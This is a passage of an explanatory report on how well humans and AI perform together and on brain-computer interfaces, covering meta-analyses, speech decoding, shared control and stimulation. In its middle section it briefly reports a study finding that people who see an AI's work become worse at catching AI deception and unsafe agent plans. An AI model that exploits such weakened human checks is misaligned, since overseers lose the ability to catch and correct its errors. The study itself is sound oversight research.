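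The choice of leader can also change how much risk a team takes. *迈向人机共生时代* (朱, 刘 and colleagues, 2025), a review by Chinese psychologists, describes an experiment with risky economic choices. People who had authority over the machine gambled more than people who shared power with it equally, and they kept gambling after losses. The equal teams were sometimes too cautious.

### What 106 experiments found

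The standard reference on whether such teams work is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools the results of experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes.

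The unit is Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, or typical spread, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The AI helped the people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

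The results varied greatly with the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27, but when they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

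Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one group's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, so a plausible explanation is that people who know a subject also know when to overrule the AI.

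Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the result is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers had conditions with feedback. When the AI explained itself but people got no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes zero. This makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong, and people need to see outcomes to learn the difference. But none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the studies that offered it may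 have differed in other ways.

### Whether newer models change the result

There were good reasons to think the 2024 finding would not last. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate the most capable language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, combining people and AI was neither better nor worse overall.

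So far, though, the pattern has held. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely new studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect size of 0.35. That shortfall is slightly larger than in 2024, though the confidence intervals overlap.

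The figure of 0.35 is less solid than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9 per cent, come with a measurement of the AI alone, and it is impossible to tell from the rest whether the person added anything. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, while the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The authors accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models were probably already out of date.

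The positive finding on creative work has the same gap. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools 21 comparisons and finds that people with generative AI produced more creative ideas than people without it, with a modest effect size of 0.27. This comparison doesn't show what the AI would have produced alone.

Some recent teams of a person and an AI do perform better than either member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-management experiment in which a conventional algorithm first recommended a decision. The final decision was then made by a person, a language model, or a person advised by the model. People advised by the model scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent more than the better of the other two, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment covered only three stock-control problems, so it shows that such gains are possible but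 not how common they are.

Forecasting gave the opposite result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about new business ventures with what later happened. Adding the best human expert's predictions to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve accuracy. Only adding another language model's predictions helped, and only marginally. However, the researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the people and the models never discussed a case.

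In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a division beforehand, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The newer evidence is also correlational, but it fits the common-sense view that people should do the parts they are better at and not redo every decision the AI has made.

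### The arithmetic of disagreement

A good AI is hard for a person to improve on because the AI is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose a person answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to err on the questions the person gets wrong. Both are right on 72 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). They disagree on the remaining 26 per cent, with the AI right on 18 per cent of all questions and the person on 8 per cent.

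If the pair settles disagreements by tossing a coin, it gets half of the 26 right and scores 72 + 13 = 85 per cent, which is better than the person but worse than the AI. If it always sides with the AI, it gets 18 of the 26 right, about 69 per cent, and only matches the AI's score of 90 per cent. To beat the AI, the pair must settle more than 18 of the 26 correctly.

In general, if the person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, the share of disagreements that the pair must get right is *a*(1 − *p*) divided by *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*). For a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, this gives:

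| AI right alone | They disagree | Person right in a disagreement | Result of a coin toss | Share to settle correctly | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 80% | over 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% | 85% | over 69% | 98% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 4% | 89.5% | over 96% | 99.8% |

With the best AI in the table, the person and the AI disagree on 206 questions out of 1,000, and the person is right on 8 of them. Overruling the AI on only those 8 raises the pair's accuracy from 99 to 99.8 per cent, but if the person also overrules it wrongly 9 times, the pair does worse than the AI alone. As the AI improves, the person therefore has less to contribute and finds it harder to tell when to overrule it, which is the basis of the argument that humans become the bottleneck.

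The 80 per cent is an average, though, and a person may still be far better than the AI on some recognisable kind of question, in which case those questions should go to the person from the start. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the AI's rare errors include a fatal drug dose, preventing them may be worth a number of needless corrections elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that a high-stakes decision can justify keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average.

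In practice, people and AI do not make errors independently, so they can correct each other less often. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, covering topics such as facts, bias, deception by AI and unsafe actions by AI agents. They chose material that is difficult for models. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the groups would have been right and the model wrong on about 22 per cent of questions. The actual figure was 12.7 per cent, because questions that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other.

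Even so, there was plenty to gain, because always picking the right side would have given 78 per cent accuracy. The model was right where the people were wrong on 15.5 per cent of questions. When only one side was right, a combination had to pick that side just 55 per cent of the time to match the better source. Shi and colleagues tried to do this automatically, for example by taking the more confident side's answer. Across 260 configurations with two models, even the best rule for each configuration averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Stated confidence did not reliably show which side was right.

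### Over-reliance and lost practice

In those trials people and models answered separately. Shi and colleagues also let people see the AI's work before answering, and this made the human contribution less useful. In one version the model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other it broke the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. On questions the model got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from about 36 per cent without help to 21 and 22 per cent with it. Their accuracy rose on questions the model got right.

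Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal that people had become more like the AI. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the system is little use as a check on it. On a test about deception, when the list included the right answer but the model's top answer was wrong, people who chose from the list were right only 11 per cent of the time. That is worse than picking at random, even though nobody had told them which answer was the model's top one. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, with accuracy falling from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 and 84.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the help may not be the only cause.

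People can also trust a machine too little. 朱 and colleagues describe users who expect a machine never to err and distrust it after it makes a mistake, even when its record is better than theirs. The researchers recommend training users in what a system can and cannot do, but warn that too much explanation can overload them and may even make serious errors harder to notice.

A separate worry is that people who rely on AI lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, according to *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* (Digital Health). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The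 Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such AI performed when it was off.

The study used records from four Polish centres. Every doctor in it had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 per cent, Scientific American reports. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

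The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but its cause is uncertain. The doctors were not randomly assigned to get used to AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (comment for the UK Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors with that much more work might find less, with or without AI.

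"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to forget something one has done 2,000 times, and the researchers suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they expect the AI to help. Lost focus is presumably easier to recover than lost skill. Telling the two apart would require following the same doctors for longer, including after they stop using the AI. 高, 赵 and colleagues (2026), in *迈向以人为中心的人−AI 交互*, a review from Zhejiang University, acknowledge that there is too little long-term data to judge loss of skill or mental dependence in human-AI teams generally.

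### From a screen to an implant

Supporters of a direct link expect it to improve such teams. 朱 and colleagues predict that BCIs will capture a user's intentions and emotions in real time and markedly improve the speed and accuracy of joint decisions. The experiments give some reason to doubt that accuracy would improve. Participants could read the AI's answer on a screen in seconds, but they lacked a way of knowing whether to believe it. An implant that delivered the same answer faster would not solve that problem, and it would give them less time to think about it.

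It would be different if the implant carried information that people cannot put into words. 高 and colleagues propose combining BCIs with eye tracking and other bodily signals to detect workload, trust and intention, so the system can adjust to the person. If brain signals showed when someone's hunch was reliable, those signals might settle disagreements better than the confidence ratings did for Shi and colleagues. Researchers could test this with an EEG cap before anyone considers surgery.

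The team results mostly don't apply to medical implants. Vaccaro and colleagues needed separate scores for the person alone and the AI alone, and they noted in 2024 that this excludes tasks neither can do without the other. Typing through an implant is such a task for a paralysed man, because neither he nor the decoder can produce the text alone. The disappointing averages apply to healthy people who could do the job themselves or leave it to the AI.

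Laboratory sessions are also short, whereas a person might use an implant for years, with a decoder that adapts to them. Berger's results suggest that people work better with AI when they can learn from outcomes. A user moving a cursor sees at once where it goes, but may not find out for years, if ever, whether advice about changing jobs was right. Long use would therefore not necessarily teach anyone when to trust such advice.

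The biggest difference from shared control through a BCI is that people in these experiments knew which suggestions came from the AI. They could compare a suggestion with their own answer and reject it, even if they often didn't. Under shared control, the user may never see a separate suggestion to reject. People who follow bad advice from a clearly labelled source seem unlikely to get better at resisting it without the label, but team experiments cannot settle that.

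## Experiments that connect brains to AI

In a speech brain-computer interface (BCI), brain signals rarely show exactly which words the user meant, so a language model picks the most likely sentence. That sentence goes straight to the screen or loudspeaker without being labelled as the AI's suggestion. Most of these experiments have only a handful of participants, which is enough to show that a method can work, but not how often it would work in other people.

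### From electrodes to a sentence

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, describe such a system from end to end. One of its users, a man with ALS known as T15, has four grids of 64 electrodes each in and around the brain area that controls speech movements. Each electrode takes 30,000 readings a second, for a total of about 7.7 million.

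The pulses of nearby neurons are fast, so software filters out the slow changes in voltage. It then cuts the recording into slices of 10 or 20 milliseconds and keeps two numbers per electrode for each slice: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which is a rough count of pulses, and the strength of the fast part of the signal. That makes 512 numbers per slice. Because the signals drift during a session, the software also subtracts each electrode's average.

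A neural network turns the slices into probabilities for phonemes, the roughly 40 sounds that make up English words. The language model comes last. It has a vocabulary of 125,000 words and estimates how likely each word is after the four before it, which is primitive by the standards of a chatbot. A search program then looks for the sentence *W* that best fits the signals *S*, typically by making this sum as large as possible:

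log P(*S* | *W*) + λ log P(*W*)

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the brain signals. The second measures how common the sentence is, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose a patient tries to say "Bring my bills". The sounds b and p are easy to confuse, and the signals make "bills" more likely than "pills" by only 60 to 40. If "Bring my pills" is three times as common in the text that trained the language model, and λ is 1, the system chooses "pills" by two to one (0.4 × 3 against 0.6 × 1), and the carer brings medicine. Without the language model, the output would contain more mistakes, but many would be obvious nonsense. This mistake is harder to notice because the sentence makes sense.

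Decoding Mandarin depends even more on the language model. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, point out that the syllable *jiā* can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good". A decoder that works from speech movements cannot tell these characters apart even if it identifies every syllable correctly, so the language model has to choose between them. The choice matters when the user is writing a letter, but not when the device speaks the sentence aloud.

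In Qian and colleagues' experiment, brain signals alone gave the right character 61.5 per cent of the time. Adding their language model raised this to 73.1 per cent, which removed about 30 per cent of the errors. They had trained the model partly on phrases for commanding a robotic arm or an avatar, which is less suitable for users who want to talk about other things.

### The best speech results of 2025 and 2026

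Brain implants that turn neural signals into text have become faster. Physics World's *mental handwriting brain computer interface turns neural signals into text* reports 40 characters a minute for earlier implants that moved a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, and 90 for a system that decoded imagined handwriting. A Stanford implant later reached 62 words a minute by decoding attempted speech, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*.

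The most impressive recent claim comes from Shanghai, where in September 2026 surgeons gave two wireless implants, with 512 channels in all, to a woman with ALS whose husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said. One implant records signals for moving the mouth and tongue, and the other records signals for the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that, after more than a month of training, the system decoded open-ended speech with over 95 per cent of characters correct. A large language model resolved the ambiguous words. The team has not yet published a paper.

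In the United States, Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used its implant to answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Choosing her own words is a harder test than copying sentences that researchers select, because the researchers don't know the right answer in advance. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives a typing rate of about 22 words a minute.

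| Study | People | What they did | Speed | Errors | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues | 3 | Imagined sentences, 50-word vocabulary | Not compared here | 14 to 33% of words | Yes |
| Kunz and colleagues | 2 | Imagined sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | Not compared here | 26 to 54% of words | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 | Read five fixed sentences aloud | 49.7 characters a minute | 27% of characters | Yes |
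| Shanghai trial, from Inside BCI | 1 | Tried to speak aloud, open vocabulary | About 80 characters a minute | Under 5% of characters | No |
| Shanghai trial, from Inside BCI | 1 | Recited silently, open vocabulary | About 110 characters a minute | Under 10% of characters | No |

The vocabulary matters as much as the error rate, because a language model has few alternatives to choose from with 50 words and even fewer with five fixed sentences. Small mistakes also add up. When Qian's participant gave spoken commands to a robotic arm, the system got 78.3 per cent of the characters right but only 54 per cent of the commands, because a command of up to three characters counted only if all of them were correct.

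### NeuroXess and 300 characters a minute

According to Geekweek's *Łączą AI z interfejsami mózg-komputer. Przełomowa współpraca Chin z USA*, the Shanghai company NeuroXess claims that its system decoded Mandarin in real time at about 300 characters a minute, faster than native speakers talk on average. The result came from a patient with epilepsy, and Inside BCI describes it as unpublished. Geekweek reports that the researchers are preparing papers on their trials.

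Liu, writing for Jiemian News, instead gives about 307 characters a minute as a forecast of the speed that AI-assisted models could eventually reach. In Jiemian News' *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*, the company's founder, Tao Hu, hopes for 300 *words* a minute. That would be considerably faster, because many Chinese words have two characters.

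The best available check on the claim is a paper by Qian and colleagues, which used a NeuroXess implant and has co-authors from the company. Their system reached 49.7 characters a minute, about a sixth of the claimed speed. The participant could speak normally, and the system used a microphone, not her brain activity, to detect when each syllable began. But she read slowly and paused between characters on purpose, so 49.7 is not the implant's limit.

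The claim of 300 characters a minute may turn out to be true, but the speed alone would not mean much, because a language model can produce thousands of characters a minute without any brain input. The paper would have to show how many of the 300 characters the patient chose, and with what vocabulary.

### Decoding words that nobody tried to say

Most speech BCIs require users to try to speak, which is tiring for someone who can barely move their face. Kunz and colleagues tested whether imagining the words could work instead. They recorded brain activity from four people with severe speech loss, three with ALS and one stroke survivor, as they attempted, imagined, heard or silently read seven short words.

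In the brain areas that worked best, the patterns for a given word looked similar across these activities. Imagined words mostly produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted words. For one participant, a program could identify attempted words 97.9 per cent of the time and imagined words 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing.

Whole sentences were much harder to decode. With the full vocabulary, between 26 and 54 per cent of words were wrong. By comparison, Card and colleagues reported in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024) that 97.5 per cent of T15's words were decoded correctly when he tried to speak. The participants in the inner-speech study still preferred imagining speech to attempting it, because it took less effort and looked more natural.

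The similarity between imagined and attempted words also creates a risk to mental privacy. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined speech better than chance. Kunz and colleagues then looked for words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine. In one experiment, a woman memorised three arrows and moved a joystick in the same directions. Her speech area carried information about the arrows, and more of it when the researchers asked her to remember them as words rather than as a picture.

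In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The researchers attached a language model that could output only numbers, so producing numbers was not in itself evidence that the program had detected counting. But the numbers tended to rise as the participants went on counting, and did not rise when the same program processed signals from ordinary imagined sentences.

When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about a favourite food or a film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, so the technique is far from reading someone's mind. They declined to print the decoded sentences because only the participant knows what he or she was thinking, which makes the output hard to check.

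The researchers tried two safeguards. The first, for systems that decode attempted speech, was to train the network to treat imagined sentences as silence. This worked on recorded data without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they have not yet tested it in live use. The network can distinguish the two because trying to speak produces a distinct signal, even in a man who can move only his eyes.

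Researchers added a password to systems that decode imagined speech, so the device stays locked until the user imagines a particular keyword. In live tests with one woman, the system was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had imagined the keyword. The confidence interval runs from 93.2 to 99.97 per cent, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from one in 15 to one in several thousand.

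The password prevents the device from voicing inner speech that the user didn't mean to share, but a computer has to process the user's inner speech continuously to detect the keyword. The password therefore protects users better from embarrassment than from whoever holds the recordings.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes what a device can decode from what a person has authorised. Someone may prepare a word and then decide against it, or feel an emotion they don't want to announce. More electrodes would reveal more of these states, but the user would still have to confirm which to express. Confirming takes time, and a predictive language model saves time partly by requiring fewer confirmations.

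### A copilot for the cursor and the robotic arm

The same kind of guessing can guide movement. Some implants leave the steering to the user. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025), one paralysed person flew a quadcopter in a game using an implant that decoded finger movements. EEG is usually too blurred for such fine control, so a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) added what it calls an AI copilot to an EEG system and tested it on three healthy people and one person paralysed from the waist down.

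*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, describes the first two stages. A neural network picks out patterns in the EEG that relate to movement. A Kalman filter then combines two estimates of the intended movement, one predicted from the moment before and one based on the new signals. It gives more weight to the more reliable estimate. The decoder keeps adjusting as the person uses it.

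The copilot then works out the likely goal. For the robotic arm, a camera shows where the blocks are, and the copilot combines their positions with the decoded direction. If the user seems to be steering the arm roughly towards a block, the copilot helps the arm reach it and pick it up. A rough direction is enough when there are only a few things on the table, so the copilot does not need to read the word "block" in the user's brain.

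With the copilot, the healthy participants hit 2.1 times as many cursor targets in a given time, and the paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many. Without the copilot, the paralysed participant could not complete the task of moving blocks one after another with the arm. With it, the participant succeeded 93 per cent of the time.

The user must have contributed something, because the blocks and their destinations varied at random and the AI could not have known them in advance. This looks like a sensible division of labour, in which the person chooses and the machine does the fiddly part. It also fits the finding that human-AI teams do better when each side has its own part of the task. But four people is a very small sample, and all four could probably have picked up the blocks by hand, since paralysis from the waist down leaves the hands working.

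An arm that succeeds 93 per cent of the time fails about once in 14 attempts. What a wrong guess does depends on how much control the AI has. In a simple version of shared control, which is not necessarily the UCLA team's, the computer takes a weighted average:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × AI's command

Suppose the user steers left at full speed (−1) and the AI has settled on a target to the right (+1). If α is 0.3, the cursor still moves left, but at only 0.4 of full speed. If α is 0.7, it moves right at the same speed, and the user can't reverse it by steering harder. The user can regain control only if the AI revises its guess or there is a separate way to switch it off. A high α helps most when the brain signals are poor, which is also when the user is least able to correct a mistake.

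Everyday settings are harder to work in than a table of blocks. A kitchen, for example, has hundreds of objects, and the user may want one that the camera cannot see. The review lists unknown targets and changing surroundings among the problems for future work.

Other designs divide the work between user and machine differently. Geekweek describes a planned Chinese wheelchair for people with ALS. A headband would record brain activity, and an AI would check the user's intention against the direction of their gaze. In China a paralysed man has also steered a wheelchair through his neighbourhood and sent a robotic dog to collect a food delivery, according to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2026). He chose the errand, and the robot presumably controlled its own walking.

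*Brain–Computer Interfaces for Human Augmentation* summarises a more unusual proposal, by Marc Cavazza, to let brain activity influence an AI's search. A BCI measures the difference in activity between the left and right front of the brain, and a program converts changes in that difference into weights for the search. The person supervises while the AI does most of the computing. This is much closer to hybrid intelligence than using a BCI to move a cursor, but it is harder to control because people are not normally aware of this difference in brain activity.

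### What stimulation can write

Researchers can write signals to the brain, but only crude ones. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) gives adaptive deep brain stimulation as the established example. Doctors place electrodes deep in the brain of someone with Parkinson's disease, and the device adjusts the current in response to signals that track the symptoms, whereas older devices stimulate at a constant level. In a blinded trial with four patients, Oehrn and colleagues (2024) found that the adaptive version roughly halved the time patients spent with their most troublesome movement symptom.

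The device is a true closed loop and a valuable treatment. It changes how well a person moves but sends the brain no information about where to go.

*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients studied lists of words while a program predicted from their brain activity whether they were likely to remember each one. When the program predicted that a patient was likely to forget a word, the system stimulated the side of the temporal lobe. Recall improved by 15 per cent in relative terms, so a person who would have remembered 10 words might remember 11 or 12.

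The patients had to see the words first, because the current did not contain them. Stimulation apparently put the brain into a better state for storing the words, much as a good night's sleep might.

Brain stimulation can carry simple sensory information. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave one paralysed man an artificial sense of touch. Sensors in a robotic hand controlled the current delivered to the part of his brain that receives touch from his own hand. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, as he no longer had to judge by eye whether he had hold of it.

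Fernández and colleagues (2021) placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Stimulating one electrode made her see a spot of light, and stimulating several together produced patterns from which she recognised some letters and the edges of objects. This is writing to the brain in a fuller sense than changing alertness or tremor, because a letter is information. But she had to see the pattern and recognise it, as she would a letter on a page.

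The best results either improve one of the brain's functions or send the brain a simple sensation to interpret. No experiment has put a complex thought or a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, directly into a human brain.

More electrodes may not be enough to change this. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would fail unless it also fitted the beginner's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, because skill develops as all of these adjust to each other. Stimulation might speed up practice, but it can't put a finished skill into someone's brain. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer, and no experiment has settled the question.

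### Joined brains and guided rats

A machine that can read from one brain and write to another can connect two people. In BrainNet, a University of Washington experiment published in 2019, three people played a simplified version of Tetris together. Two of them could see the whole game and decided whether to rotate the falling block. They answered by looking at one of two flashing lights, and an EEG cap detected which one. The third person could not see where the block had to fit. A magnetic coil over the back of this person's head produced a flash of light for "rotate" and none for "do not rotate".

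Five groups of three played correctly 81.25 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When the researchers made one sender's messages unreliable, the receivers learned to trust the other sender. The groups therefore cooperated to some extent, but each message was a single yes or no, and the senders could have communicated more, and faster, by speaking.

Later work has mostly combined signals from several brains without stimulating any of them. *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm* describes pooling several people's EEG signals to control drones. With more people, random errors partly cancel out, so the group's command is more reliable than an individual's. This requires everyone to want the same thing, and it measures their shared intention more accurately without creating a joint mind.

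Scientists at Zhejiang University have gone further with animals. The university is a centre for what Qi, Sun and colleagues call cyborg systems (*The intersection of artificial intelligence and brain for high-performance neuroprosthesis*, 2023). In 2016 a team there that included Wu Zhaohui, later a vice minister of science, published *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving*.

One experiment compared how well six rats, a computer, and the same rats with a computer's help solved 14 mazes. The computer tracked the rat and could guide it through electrodes in its brain. The guided rats escaped most efficiently. The experiment is informative because it measured both partners alone as well as together, which most studies of people working with AI do not. The partners also had different strengths, since the rat could run and explore and the computer could keep track of where the rat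 had been.

The rat had no choice in this, however. The computer could steer it with stimulation that felt like a touch on the whiskers or a reward. In 2019 another Zhejiang team decoded a person's EEG and used it to steer a rat through a maze. The experiment linked two brains, with the person controlling the rat.

### Counting the bits

Supporters of merging often describe the problem as one of bandwidth, meaning that people think faster than they can type or talk. Engineers have a standard formula for how much information a BCI user transmits with each selection. If there are *N* options and the device gets the right one with probability *P*, the number of bits is:

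log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The first term is the information a perfect device would transmit per selection, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. With 40 options and 90 per cent accuracy, the result is 5.32 − 0.14 − 0.86, or about 4.3 bits. A device that picks at random scores zero. Multiplying by the number of selections per second gives bits per second, so a device that makes one selection every two seconds transmits about 2.2 bits per second.

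The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. An AI can badly violate the first assumption. Suppose a user wants the same option out of 40 for 90 per cent of selections, and the AI picks it every time without using the brain signals. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time, so the formula gives 4.3 bits per selection, although the user has transmitted nothing.

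Tests of cursor control avoid this by choosing targets at random. In one such test a NeuroXess patient reached 5.2 bits a second, according to Yicai Global's *NeuroXess Achieves Milestone With China’s First Battery-Integrated Brain Chip Implant*, compared with 8 to 10 for a healthy person with a mouse. Language is different, because each letter is easy to predict from the ones before it. English text carries only about one bit per character. On that basis, and with five characters to a word, the speeds compare like this if nobody makes mistakes:

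| Activity | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12.5 |
| Very fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |

The Mandarin results do not belong in this table because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter. For English, the best implant's speed is already within about a factor of two of a very fast typist's. It is still uncertain whether an implant could ever be *much* faster than speech.

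Zheng and Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that it could not. They estimated information rates for activities as different as typing, perception and memory, and repeatedly found about 10 bits a second. Jiang explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that typing through a Neuralink implant with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

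*The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, 2025) objects that the estimate leaves out the continuous work of controlling the body. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, but their fingers make countless small adjustments. If an implant could use the signals behind those adjustments, it might control a complicated machine, such as a robotic hand, at far more than 10 bits a second.

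That would help with movement, but it wouldn't necessarily let anyone express ideas faster. It would do so only if the brain already formed finished thoughts faster than the body can communicate them. Jiang acknowledges that existing measurements cannot rule this out, because they all come from people using their ordinary bodies. He considers it unlikely, since the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. This argument is suggestive, but it cannot replace a measurement. Finding a person who can reliably choose what to say through an implant at several times the speed of speech would settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

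The limit may also matter less than it seems. "Book me the cheapest train to Leeds" has 35 characters. At about one bit per character, it takes about three and a half seconds to convey at 10 bits a second, and an AI agent could then do many minutes of work. A few words can achieve a lot when the listener already knows the context. How much a user can get done with a capable agent therefore depends less on how fast they give orders than on how many decisions they leave to the AI.

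### How much of a merger exists

The experiments have produced some of the five features that separate a merger from an ordinary BCI, but in different people and with different devices.

| Feature | What researchers have shown in humans | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI with initiative | One Neuralink participant gives tasks to Grok, and Qian and colleagues' participant sent decoded speech to a language model | An AI that starts tasks unprompted through an implant, and published data on how reliably it does what the user wants |
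| Writing as well as reading | Stimulation has eased Parkinson's symptoms, improved word recall, and produced touch and simple shapes | A complex thought or a fact, or a general-purpose AI that decides what to write |
| Brain and AI adapt to each other | The UCLA decoder adjusted during use, and people learn to control cursors | Evidence of how both change over years of sharing decisions |
| Everyday thinking depends on the link | None; some patients rely on implants to communicate, but they think without them | Any case in which remembering or planning depends on the AI |
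| Healthy people use it in large numbers | Healthy volunteers have worn EEG caps in small experiments | Everyday use by healthy people on any large scale |

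## What people with implants report

Nobody has lived with a full merger, so the closest evidence comes from people who have had an implant for years. They have had time to build their lives around the device, and some have since lost it, experiences that laboratory sessions can't reproduce. Their accounts come mostly from interviews, and the same few people appear repeatedly.

If one woman grieves for her implant, an interview with her can show that such grief occurs, but not how common it is. Interviews also rarely show that the implant caused the feeling. People with brain implants are usually seriously ill, many brain illnesses affect mood and memory, and doctors often change a patient's drugs after surgery. Patients may also want to please the team that treats them, and journals are more likely to publish striking cases than uneventful ones.

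Bad experiences can also go unrecorded. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania who has interviewed many implant users, sometimes stops hearing from those with poor results, according to Kenneally's New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). Companies don't have to publish the outcomes of failed trials. The published accounts could therefore be gloomier or more cheerful than the average patient's experience.

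### Rita Leggett's epilepsy implant

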